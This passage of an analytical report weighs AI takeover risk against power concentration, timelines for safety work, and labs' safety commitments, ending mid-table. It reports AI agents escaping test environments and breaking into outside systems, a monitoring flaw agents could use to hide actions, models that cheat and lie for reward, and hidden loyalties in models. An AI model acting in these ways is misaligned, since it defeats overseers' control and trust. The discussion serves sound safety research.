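The estimate assumes that alignment works, so it also leaves out the main fear of people who want fewer developers, which is that AI systems with their own aims will gain control against human wishes (AI takeover). Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes people will do better, but still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies.

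A rough calculation shows how the two dangers trade off. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, and the chance of rule by a tiny group if no takeover happens is 23%, the total chance of one or the other is 50% + (50% × 23%), or about 62%. Suppose that having more developers halves the 23% but makes the race tighter. An increase of six or seven points in the chance of a takeover, to about 56%, would cancel the whole benefit. If the chance of a takeover started at 10%, it would take an increase of about twelve points. Both starting figures are guesses, and the calculation treats both outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

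Much of the disagreement depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, regard central control as the greater danger. Someone who expects AI to stay manageable has little reason to accept central control in exchange for a less intense race. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* adds that boycotts and elections have restrained concentrated power, as with Standard Oil and AT&T, but that these checks depend on people's labour being worth something. If AI can do everyone's work more cheaply, the public may not be able to regain power it has lost.

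One reply is that spreading AI out can be just as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published model. Another is that having many developers doesn't make people's labour valuable again. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could itself push people out, without a planned coup or an AI rebellion. Companies, governments and even cultures that kept humans in charge would be outcompeted by those that replaced humans with AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care about its citizens.

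These replies show that dispersing AI is not enough by itself, though they don't refute the critics. Several strong developers could stop one another from seizing power and still leave most people with no influence over any of them.

### Do more developers mean more independence?

Governments can reduce the risk of a hidden loyalty by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised. With one supplier, a plot succeeds 5% of the time. With three independent suppliers, and a system that needs two of them to agree before it acts, the chance falls to 0.7%. But if any one of the three can do the damage alone, it rises to 14%. Buying from more suppliers therefore helps only if the government also prevents any single supplier's system from acting unchecked.

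The suppliers must also be different enough to fail separately. Cotra expects developers to use broadly similar methods to train the AI systems that will protect countries from one another, which could give those systems similar reasons to undermine human control. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed, in which case having two rival developers would be no safer than having one.

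Some of the ways followers catch up could make this worse. A lab that trains its model on the leader's answers may copy the leader's flaws along with its skills, and labs that build on the same open-weight model inherit its flaws. When such a lab reaches the frontier, it may not add an independent opinion, even though the number of developers has grown. A lab that used a different training method would be more valuable as a check, even if its model was slightly worse.

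Competition also gives outsiders more evidence for judging the labs. Customers can compare models, labs have a motive to find faults in one another's work, and employees who object can leave for a rival. Coxon could criticise two companies because he had worked at both. A single secret project would give outsiders fewer ways to judge it, and its staff could not do the same work elsewhere. Even with several labs, outside scrutiny can be difficult. Sharma and Monalisa warn that university researchers increasingly depend on private companies for access to the best models and enough compute, and a researcher who relies on a company may hesitate to criticise it.

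A single developer would also decide how its AI handled questions on which people disagree. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the company alone decides whether and how to use such advice, and that it never asked the public whether it should build the technology at all. More companies would give users a choice of values, but wouldn't give the public a say in whether the technology is built. They could even make it harder to stop, since opponents would have to stop every company.

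Power could also become concentrated without any dramatic event. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a future where elections continue but voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most money. People accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. This could happen even with several competing AI companies. It would still be a big change from today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

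### Should the West have a single project?

Some people have proposed merging Western efforts to build AGI into one project, like the Manhattan Project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) assume that this would probably need heavy US government involvement. Merging would end the race between Western labs and let them pool resources. It would also give spies fewer targets, although a government that could protect one project well might be able to protect two or three.

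The effect on China is harder to predict. If the merged project were faster than the separate companies, the American lead would grow and both sides might feel less need to rush. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might respond by speeding up its work. Or the merged project might be slower, since it would have more bureaucracy and less competition to drive new ideas. People who fear a takeover might welcome the delay, as long as China did not use it to catch up.

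Such a merger might achieve less than its supporters hope. In the racing model, average safety is 33% both with five teams at half enmity and with two teams at full enmity. If the merger turned a moderately hostile contest between companies into a bitter one between two states, the added hostility would cancel all the benefit of having fewer teams. States might well be more hostile than companies, because losing this race could threaten their survival. But two governments can sign a treaty and back it with inspections, while companies that agree to slow down may break competition law.

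Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising development in a single project would be bad overall because of the risk from concentrated power, but considers the question very unclear. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement comes about rather than trying to make a single project more likely. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and nothing since has settled the question. The newer estimates support the worry about power. In them, an elected leader working with the top AI company is one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. A government-run project would put that leader and company together from the start.

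Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the same worry in a CBS interview in September 2026. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that he said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to set up. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company out of government hands, but his concern is consistent with the estimates. An international project might be harder for one leader to capture than a national one, but it would reach agreement more slowly, and each member would need some protection against the others taking over the project.

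### Two ways to have few developers and limit their power

It would be better to keep the advantages of a clear leader while preventing the leader from abusing its position. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but rejects this because it would be difficult to engineer and would probably leave them less time for safety. She is more interested in two rules. Companies would have to offer any model they use internally for sale to everyone. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

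The sales rule would address the danger of exclusive access by allowing few developers but many users. A leader could no longer keep a vastly better AI to itself, and others could use the same model to defend themselves.

But rivals could also buy the model and use it to speed up their own research or train on its answers, which would shrink the leader's advantage. In the earlier example, a leader with a capability of 0.9 had a lead of 0.2. If buying the leader's model raised the runner-up from 0.7 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The rule would bring back some of the racing that Cotra wants to avoid. It would also give a developer less time to study a dangerous model before others have it, since the company couldn't use the model for its own safety research without putting it on sale.

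Selling to everyone would also help criminals. Under the sales rule as Cotra words it, Anthropic could not have used Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking, while offering it only to selected partners. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that distributing powerful AI widely has risks too, which people must weigh carefully against the benefits. A narrower rule might require companies to share their models with several independent bodies, such as government agencies and outside auditors. This would keep much of the protection against one company having sole use of a powerful model, with less risk of misuse, but someone would have to decide which bodies qualified.

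Access to a model doesn't guarantee equal power either. A lab could sell its best AI to everyone and still run far more copies than any customer could afford. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the example of a developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit and comes to dominate the economy. And if the developer had built a hidden loyalty into the model, selling the model would spread that loyalty to every customer. The sales rule is therefore much safer when combined with the rule on training.

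Training models to obey the law avoids more of the trade-off. It doesn't strengthen rivals or give criminals better tools, and it would work even if there were only one developer. If it succeeded, a company's AI would refuse its chief executive's order to help with a coup. The leading developer could then use a long lead for safety without being able to use it against everyone else.

However, this only works if developers can train AI to reliably obey anything at all. Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. A model trained to obey the law might similarly learn only to appear to obey it. So the rule is most useful in the optimistic case that the 23% estimate assumes, where alignment works and the remaining danger comes from people.

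Training models to obey the law restrains companies better than governments. A head of government can change the law, reinterpret it or ignore the courts, and an autocrat may have written the law. Davidson and colleagues expect that a powerful leader could push for military AI to put the leader's commands above legal limits. Since most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, much of it would remain even if models obeyed the law. Developers could train models to refuse certain actions, such as attacking civilians, whatever the law says. But someone would have to choose those actions, and a government could demand a version without the restrictions.

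Both rules need a third party to check that companies follow them, as Cotra acknowledges. Otherwise, a company could use a model in secret or build a hidden loyalty into it. The checkers would need to see the company's internal models, its training data and the instructions its staff gave. The United States has no such system. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A board might catch an employee who tampered with a model, but it is a weak safeguard against a chief executive who controls it.

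## How do short timelines change which work is worth most?

The sooner transformative AI arrives, the more likely it is that one of today's leading companies will build it. A new company needs years to catch up, and a country that wants to make its own advanced chips needs longer. Short timelines therefore support the concentration assumption. They also change which work is worth doing, since a project that takes five years to produce results comes too late if the important decisions happen in two.

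### Who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The percentages in the table are their personal guesses.

| | 2027 (short) | 2035 (medium) | 2045 (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American labs | Probably American, but perhaps a different company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
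| Chance that the US beats China to AGI (MacAskill) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the US gains a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals (Taylor) | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance that China gains one (Taylor) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Takeoff | Fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

High costs will probably still keep the number of leading AI companies small in 2035, even if the leaders change. A short timeline protects today's companies more from new rivals than from their own government. A government might need many years to build a frontier lab from nothing, but it could take over an existing one within months.

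In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how much could change by 2035. The United States will be in the presidential term after next. A bubble may have burst and ruined the companies that expanded too fast. American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. Ord concludes that people who take longer timelines seriously should spend less time following the news about who is ahead.

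### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The first row of the table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt's forecast comes from *Timelines to what?* on Multiplier, a blog by Coefficient Giving staff, and the others come from Ord's essay. Each date is a median, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before it as after.

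| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research and development | March 2031 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work | 2032 |
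| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 |

The medians are spread over 17 years. Some of the spread comes from different definitions, since Kokotajlo's medians for his two milestones are about two years apart. But Ord's milestone isn't obviously much harder than Kokotajlo's second one, and their medians differ by eight years, so they probably disagree about the pace of progress too.

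A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for expert-level AI to arrive, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from three years to a hundred.

These forecasts also change. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo's first date was late 2029. In August, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Ord has stayed more cautious, saying in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

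Greenblatt's forecast is the easiest to compare with Forethought's scenarios because it uses the same milestone. He gives roughly a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028, so his estimate for the end of 2027 must be lower. The 2027 scenario is now about a year away, and most of these forecasters think it probably won't happen.

### Leverage and probability

An unlikely scenario can still be the best one to work on if effort does enough good there. The expected benefit of working on a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given amount of effort does if the scenario comes about.

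Forethought calculates leverage differently for two goals. For work that prevents an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, because preventing one achieves less if a dictator would rule the world anyway. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, leverage is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover, because a safeguard against coups is worth nothing if AI systems seize control first.

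### Why effort might go further on short timelines

If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort spent on it. An extra person-year of work then adds ten times as much to that chance if the total will be 1,000 person-years as it does if the total will be 10,000.

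A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, using his colleagues' median estimates. They thought early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely, but that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant because people could foresee the problem better. They also expected the later problem to receive 10 times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

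This formula assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, and that effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already had. His colleagues thought the later problem had received three times as much, which made it worth about 1.5 times as much as the early one (1 / (0.22 × 3) ≈ 1.5). The two models err in opposite directions by design. Together they suggest aiming direct research at early arrival and recruitment at late arrival.

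These numbers depend heavily, though, on how much more effort the later problem would receive, and estimates of that ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. At 1.4 times, the first result falls from 3.3 to under 0.5.

Short timelines also make it easier to direct work at the right developers. The discussion thread *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* pointed out in 2020 that on short timelines the likely developers are already known, and that some people who care about safety already work there. On longer timelines, a less sympathetic company or a government might be in charge. This advantage depends on the concentration assumption, so a planner who doubts that assumption should expect less leverage on short timelines. The list of likely developers can change quickly, as Anthropic's rise shows.

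Takeover risk is probably higher on short timelines as well, so there is more risk to reduce. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to watch it and help train it. These plans work less well if capabilities jump too quickly for the weaker models to keep up. But Forethought sees one reason for hope on short timelines, which is that today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values fairly well, whereas a later type of AI might not.

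Delaney (2026) observes in *What timelines to act on* that concern about catastrophe can lead to opposite advice about which timelines to work on, since a high risk isn't always easy to reduce. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and work on those. But someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may see a realistic chance of success only on long timelines, and should work on those instead.

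### What more time would bring

With more time, the people working on the problem can grow in number and wealth. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field comes, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Growth at that rate would multiply the community's resources by 2.1 (1.1^8) to 6 (1.25^8) over the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

Growth in the community's resources is a weaker reason to focus on later dates than it seems, because governments and companies would probably spend more on safety too, which makes each contribution matter less. If everyone's resources grew sixfold, the community's share would stay the same, and so would its effect on the chance of success under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption. A group gains leverage only if it grows faster than everyone else working on the same problem.

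Better understanding may be a stronger reason. Researchers have published detailed analyses of some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, only in the past few years, and eight more years might reveal better ways to prevent them. A slower takeoff would also lengthen the period in which AI could work as well as people but was still under human control. During that period, funders could pay for thousands of AIs to do research without recruiting and training people. However, the safety community would probably have less influence over the leading project, especially if it belonged to a government or was in China.

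### Would the future be worth more?

Forethought adds that a world that avoids AI takeover might go better on some timelines than on others. MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They each estimated the chance of avoiding four obstacles to such a future, assuming no AI takeover. Each cell of the table gives Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

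| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war and pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people thinking well about their values and striking good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
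| All four (the product) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

For Taylor, the future is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as much on medium timelines as on short ones, and for MacAskill 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.54 times. This is where Forethought's range of 30% to 50% comes from. (It gives Taylor's figure for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. The difference doesn't affect the comparison between short and medium timelines.)

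The curve has this shape because power is more likely to end up with a few people on very short timelines, and China is more likely to lead on long ones. But the first two rows alone would make the medium future only 4% more valuable by Taylor's estimates and 6% by MacAskill's. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row.

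They acknowledge that the result is tentative. They began by expecting the future to be better under longer timelines, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive would have little reason to apply the 30% to 50% premium.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives short timelines a 25% chance, medium timelines 50%, and longer ones the remaining 25%. Suppose also that the future is worth 1 on short timelines and 1.4 on medium ones. A year of the researcher's work could cut takeover risk by 2 percentage points if aimed at short timelines, or by 1 point if aimed at medium ones.

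- Short timelines: 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.50
- Medium timelines: 0.50 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.70

The work reduces risk more on short timelines (2 points compared with 1.4), but its expected value is higher on medium timelines because they are twice as likely. Short timelines would have the higher expected value if the researcher could cut the risk on them by more than 2.8 points (0.70 ÷ 0.25). The next table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

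| Chance of short / medium timelines | Futures equally valuable | Medium worth 30% more | Medium worth 40% more | Medium worth 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 37.5% / 37.5% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% / 25% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Within these ranges, the probabilities matter much more than the value of the future. A researcher unsure whether the premium should be 30% or 50% would gain more from a better forecast than from settling that question.

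*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that forecasts get too much attention, because most updates are irrelevant to anyone with a strong intervention and a plan that changes with every update is probably too fragile. The table partly supports this. Someone who could cut risk by 5 points on short timelines for every 1 point on medium timelines would choose to focus on short timelines in every row. The forecast matters to people whose options have more similar effects, and to those choosing between a quick project and a slow one.

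The example also assumes that work aimed at one timeline is useless on the other. If the work aimed at short timelines would still cut the risk by half a point on medium ones, its total benefit would be 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.5 × 1.4) = 0.85, making it the better choice. Technical research may well carry over, since the people and methods remain, but a plan for one company under its present managers is much less likely to.

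### Different advice for researchers and funders

Forethought's premium implies that, setting aside how likely each scenario is, a person working to prevent AI takeover should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 if their work would reduce the risk by at least 30% to 50% more in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this threshold. They already know the field and the people in it, and a project they start this month can still matter next year.

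Funders could hardly find good uses for tens of billions of dollars within a year or so, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Forethought therefore advises them to focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives closer to 2035. But any shares they hold in today's leading labs are likely to be worth most if AI comes soon. If a funder with longer timelines waits to spend that money, a market crash or other labs taking the lead could wipe out much of it first.

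Funders who aim at 2035 can still start spending well before then. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a 2022 model, concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. Assuming medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than a constant, low rate of spending if the median date for AGI was 2030, but only 15% better if it was 2040. A funder can both aim at 2035 and spend more now by paying for organisations that will be able to use much more money later.

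For work that improves the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on transformative AI arriving around 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then. Preventing coups looks like an exception. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% on short timelines and 7% on long ones, so a safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would cut it by 2.2 percentage points on short timelines and 0.7 on long ones. For the safeguard to be worth as much on long timelines, the chance of avoiding a takeover would have to be more than three times as high as on short ones, which is impossible if the chance on short timelines is already above a third.

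Multiplier favors short timelines more strongly. It starts from when people will make the important decisions about AI, which may be before or after the technology arrives. Greenblatt estimates that 40% of the importance of these decisions falls after 2036. The post then counts effort before 2029 as three times as effective as effort between 2029 and 2036, and effort after 2036 as a third as effective.

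| Period | Share of important decisions | Effect of effort | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and would make them 40% more effective until 2036. The degree would be worth it by the unadjusted shares, since the student would give up 15 points of importance while studying and gain 40% of the next 45, or 18. It would not be worth it by the adjusted shares, since the student would give up 44 points and gain about 17.

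The threefold figure is weakly supported. It comes from an internal survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, could be totally wrong. But the student would do better by starting work immediately even if effort before 2029 were only 1.2 times as effective as later effort (18 ÷ 15). If early effort is three times as effective, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even.

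Delaney also leans towards short timelines, though less strongly, and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI. Drawing a straight line between the two dates in Greenblatt's forecast for automated research puts the 30% date around March 2029, two years before his median. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh every date by its probability.

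### Work that pays off quickly and work that takes years

The best work for short timelines uses people, institutions and techniques that already exist, rather than trying to create new ones, which is slow. The table combines examples from Forethought and Delaney.

| Work | Why it is fast or slow | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside leading labs | The staff are already close to the decisions | Short timelines |
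| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Labs could carry them out without new discoveries | Short timelines |
| Advising American officials already in office | They have some power now, but laws can take years | Any timeline |
| Helping candidates for state or junior national office | They need years to reach a more powerful post | Medium and long timelines |
| Reaching school and university students | They have to finish their education and gain experience | Medium and long timelines |
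| Building an AI safety field in China | It needs researchers, institutions and trust | Long timelines, when China is more likely to lead |

Some safeguards are slow to take effect even when everyone agrees on them. If governments required a safety mechanism in every new AI chip, engineers would first have to design it, and chips without it would stay in use for years.

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains why it can make sense to start with work whose benefits come later. Distant threats are hard to foresee, so early research on a particular danger may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But recruiting people, learning skills and choosing a better direction are worth more the earlier they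 happen, because the benefits last longer or compound. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.

Some research must also start early because each step depends on the one before, so extra researchers can't always make up for a late start. Ord was less certain about this point because he didn't know how many years such work would take.

When he wrote, surveys of experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended spending a decade mostly on building up skills and people, then doing more direct work. That decade has passed, and the direct work is urgent if AI automates its own research by 2027. But much of his original advice still applies if that happens in 2045, about 19 years from now.

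Short timelines reduce the value of slow projects such as books. In his more recent Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to impact, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. On Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI, it would keep less than half. Even then, a book that would do three times as much good as any quicker project is still the better choice, unless the quicker project also gains a lot from being early.

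Delaney adds, in favour of fast work, that someone who prepares for short timelines can change plans if AI comes later, while someone who prepares for long ones may have no time to switch. This holds for many technical projects but not for training people or building institutions, because nobody can fit ten years of that work into the last two before AI arrives. If people announce that AI will arrive by 2027 and it doesn't, they can also lose the credibility they would need to persuade governments later.

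## What can be done inside the leading labs and alongside them?

Work inside a leading lab suits short timelines, but it helps only if the lab's managers act on their safety staff's recommendations and the lab still matters when transformative AI arrives. Managers had good reason to act on those recommendations in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

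The table shows which of the four claims in the concentration assumption each intervention needs most.

| Intervention | How it is meant to work | Claims it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Employees build safeguards and warn their managers | Continuity, lab control |
| Exportable research | Outsiders develop methods that any lab can adopt | Lab control |
| A minimal plan | A lab in a hurry takes the precautions it can't do without | Lag, lab control |
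| Secure weights | Nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards | Lag |
| Outside evaluators | Independent experts check the lab's claims and publish what they find | Fewness, lab control |
| Investment | Shareholders gain money to give away, or a say in decisions | Continuity for money, lab control for influence |

### Ten people in a careless company

Many safety plans assume a responsible developer with a comfortable lead. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, plans for a rushed company whose managers claim to take the danger seriously but don't, while about ten employees do. He thinks at least some leading companies will be like this if transformative AI arrives soon.

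The ten have little political capital, so they can only do things that the company finds easier to allow than to fire them over. Their safeguards have to use few resources (he imagines them having 3% of the company's compute) and must not interfere with anyone else's work. They might, for example, monitor how the company uses its own AI and handle all the complicated parts of that job themselves. They could also collect evidence of danger to change their managers' minds.

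One commenter with experience at Google replied that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work. He argued that ten people in a company of 1,000 would start with a claim to 1% of the compute but probably end up with about 0.3%, because managers would value their work less than other research. But he accepted that the team could check records of AI activity after the fact, and that 0.3% would be enough for useful work. Other commenters expected secretive companies to keep the ten away from risky projects or stop hiring such people.

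OpenAI's record supports the doubts about compute. It promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI closed it the same week, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed a 20% pledge for safety in general.

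But even a small share of a leading lab's budget is a lot of money. At Anthropic's recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, 0.3% would be about $30 million and 3% about $300 million. A team of ten could do a great deal with either amount, so permission to change how other people work may be harder to get than compute.

### Research that a lab can adopt at once

Far more people worried about AI risk will be outside a careless company than inside it. Shlegeris therefore wants outsiders, including staff at other labs, to develop safety methods that need few resources and that the ten worried people inside could use. If one careless company is clearly ahead, its more careful rivals might do more good by working on methods for the leader than by making their own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced, staff at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there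 and leave general research to others.

Working on methods that apply to most models is the safest choice for anyone who doubts that today's leading labs will stay ahead, because it doesn't require guessing which lab will lead. Someone at the leading lab must still be willing and able to use the method.

### A plan for a lab in a hurry

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asks what to tell a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He sets two minimum goals:

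1. By the time its AI can replace a top researcher, the company must have secured its model weights and research methods. Otherwise a thief could run the model without safeguards, or the model could copy itself out.
2. The first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means pursuing aims of its own while pretending to cooperate.

The company would then use this AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, before building anything more powerful. Until then it would rely on improved versions of existing methods. It would keep the model's written reasoning readable, even if that doubled the running cost, and monitor both the reasoning and the model's actions. It would also need safeguards that work when the reasoning can't be trusted. Hobbhahn compares this to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, and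 he admits the plan is inconsistent. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse the higher running costs.

Three months is a lot to ask of a company with a close rival. It would use up most of the four-month lead that Anthropic had in November 2026, and a lab without a lead would fall behind.

OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of the kind Hobbhahn wanted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it covers all training and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it monitors. Hobbhahn had suggested that the simplest monitors would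 cost almost nothing, but OpenAI's system also uses AI investigators to follow up suspicious cases. A team of ten could hardly have imposed this extra cost on everyone else, but OpenAI's managers did so after the Hugging Face break-in.

The monitoring also had flaws. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

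Labs are still working towards the security level Hobbhahn asks for, which is at least SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. According to Mowshowitz's review, Anthropic's current safety policy recommends the same level to the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. In the autumn, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do this without being seen by its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent might still have copied data out before anyone reacted.

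Good security keeps followers behind only until they can build an equally good model themselves. It can also make other safeguards harder to apply, since a company that shares information with as few people as possible may keep it from its own safety team and outside evaluators.

### Promises that lasted until they became expensive

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not fully kept the second promise. A spokesperson answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy.

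In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It would no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. This is the pressure that the racing model describes. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, supported the change and thinks the earlier commitments were a mistake.

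Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it can revise, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and board, among others, can veto big advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly but accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. He also says the old policy led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies, which California and New York later drew on for their laws. The old policy's promise to pause may have done more good through these imitators than by binding Anthropic.

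Labs also have a mixed record of keeping promises to give outsiders access. Several agreed in 2023 to let the British government's AI safety institute test models before release. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, could not establish whether OpenAI had.

### What the pauses of 2026 involved

Both leading labs paused some training anyway, within months of Anthropic's policy change. OpenAI twice stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

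| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
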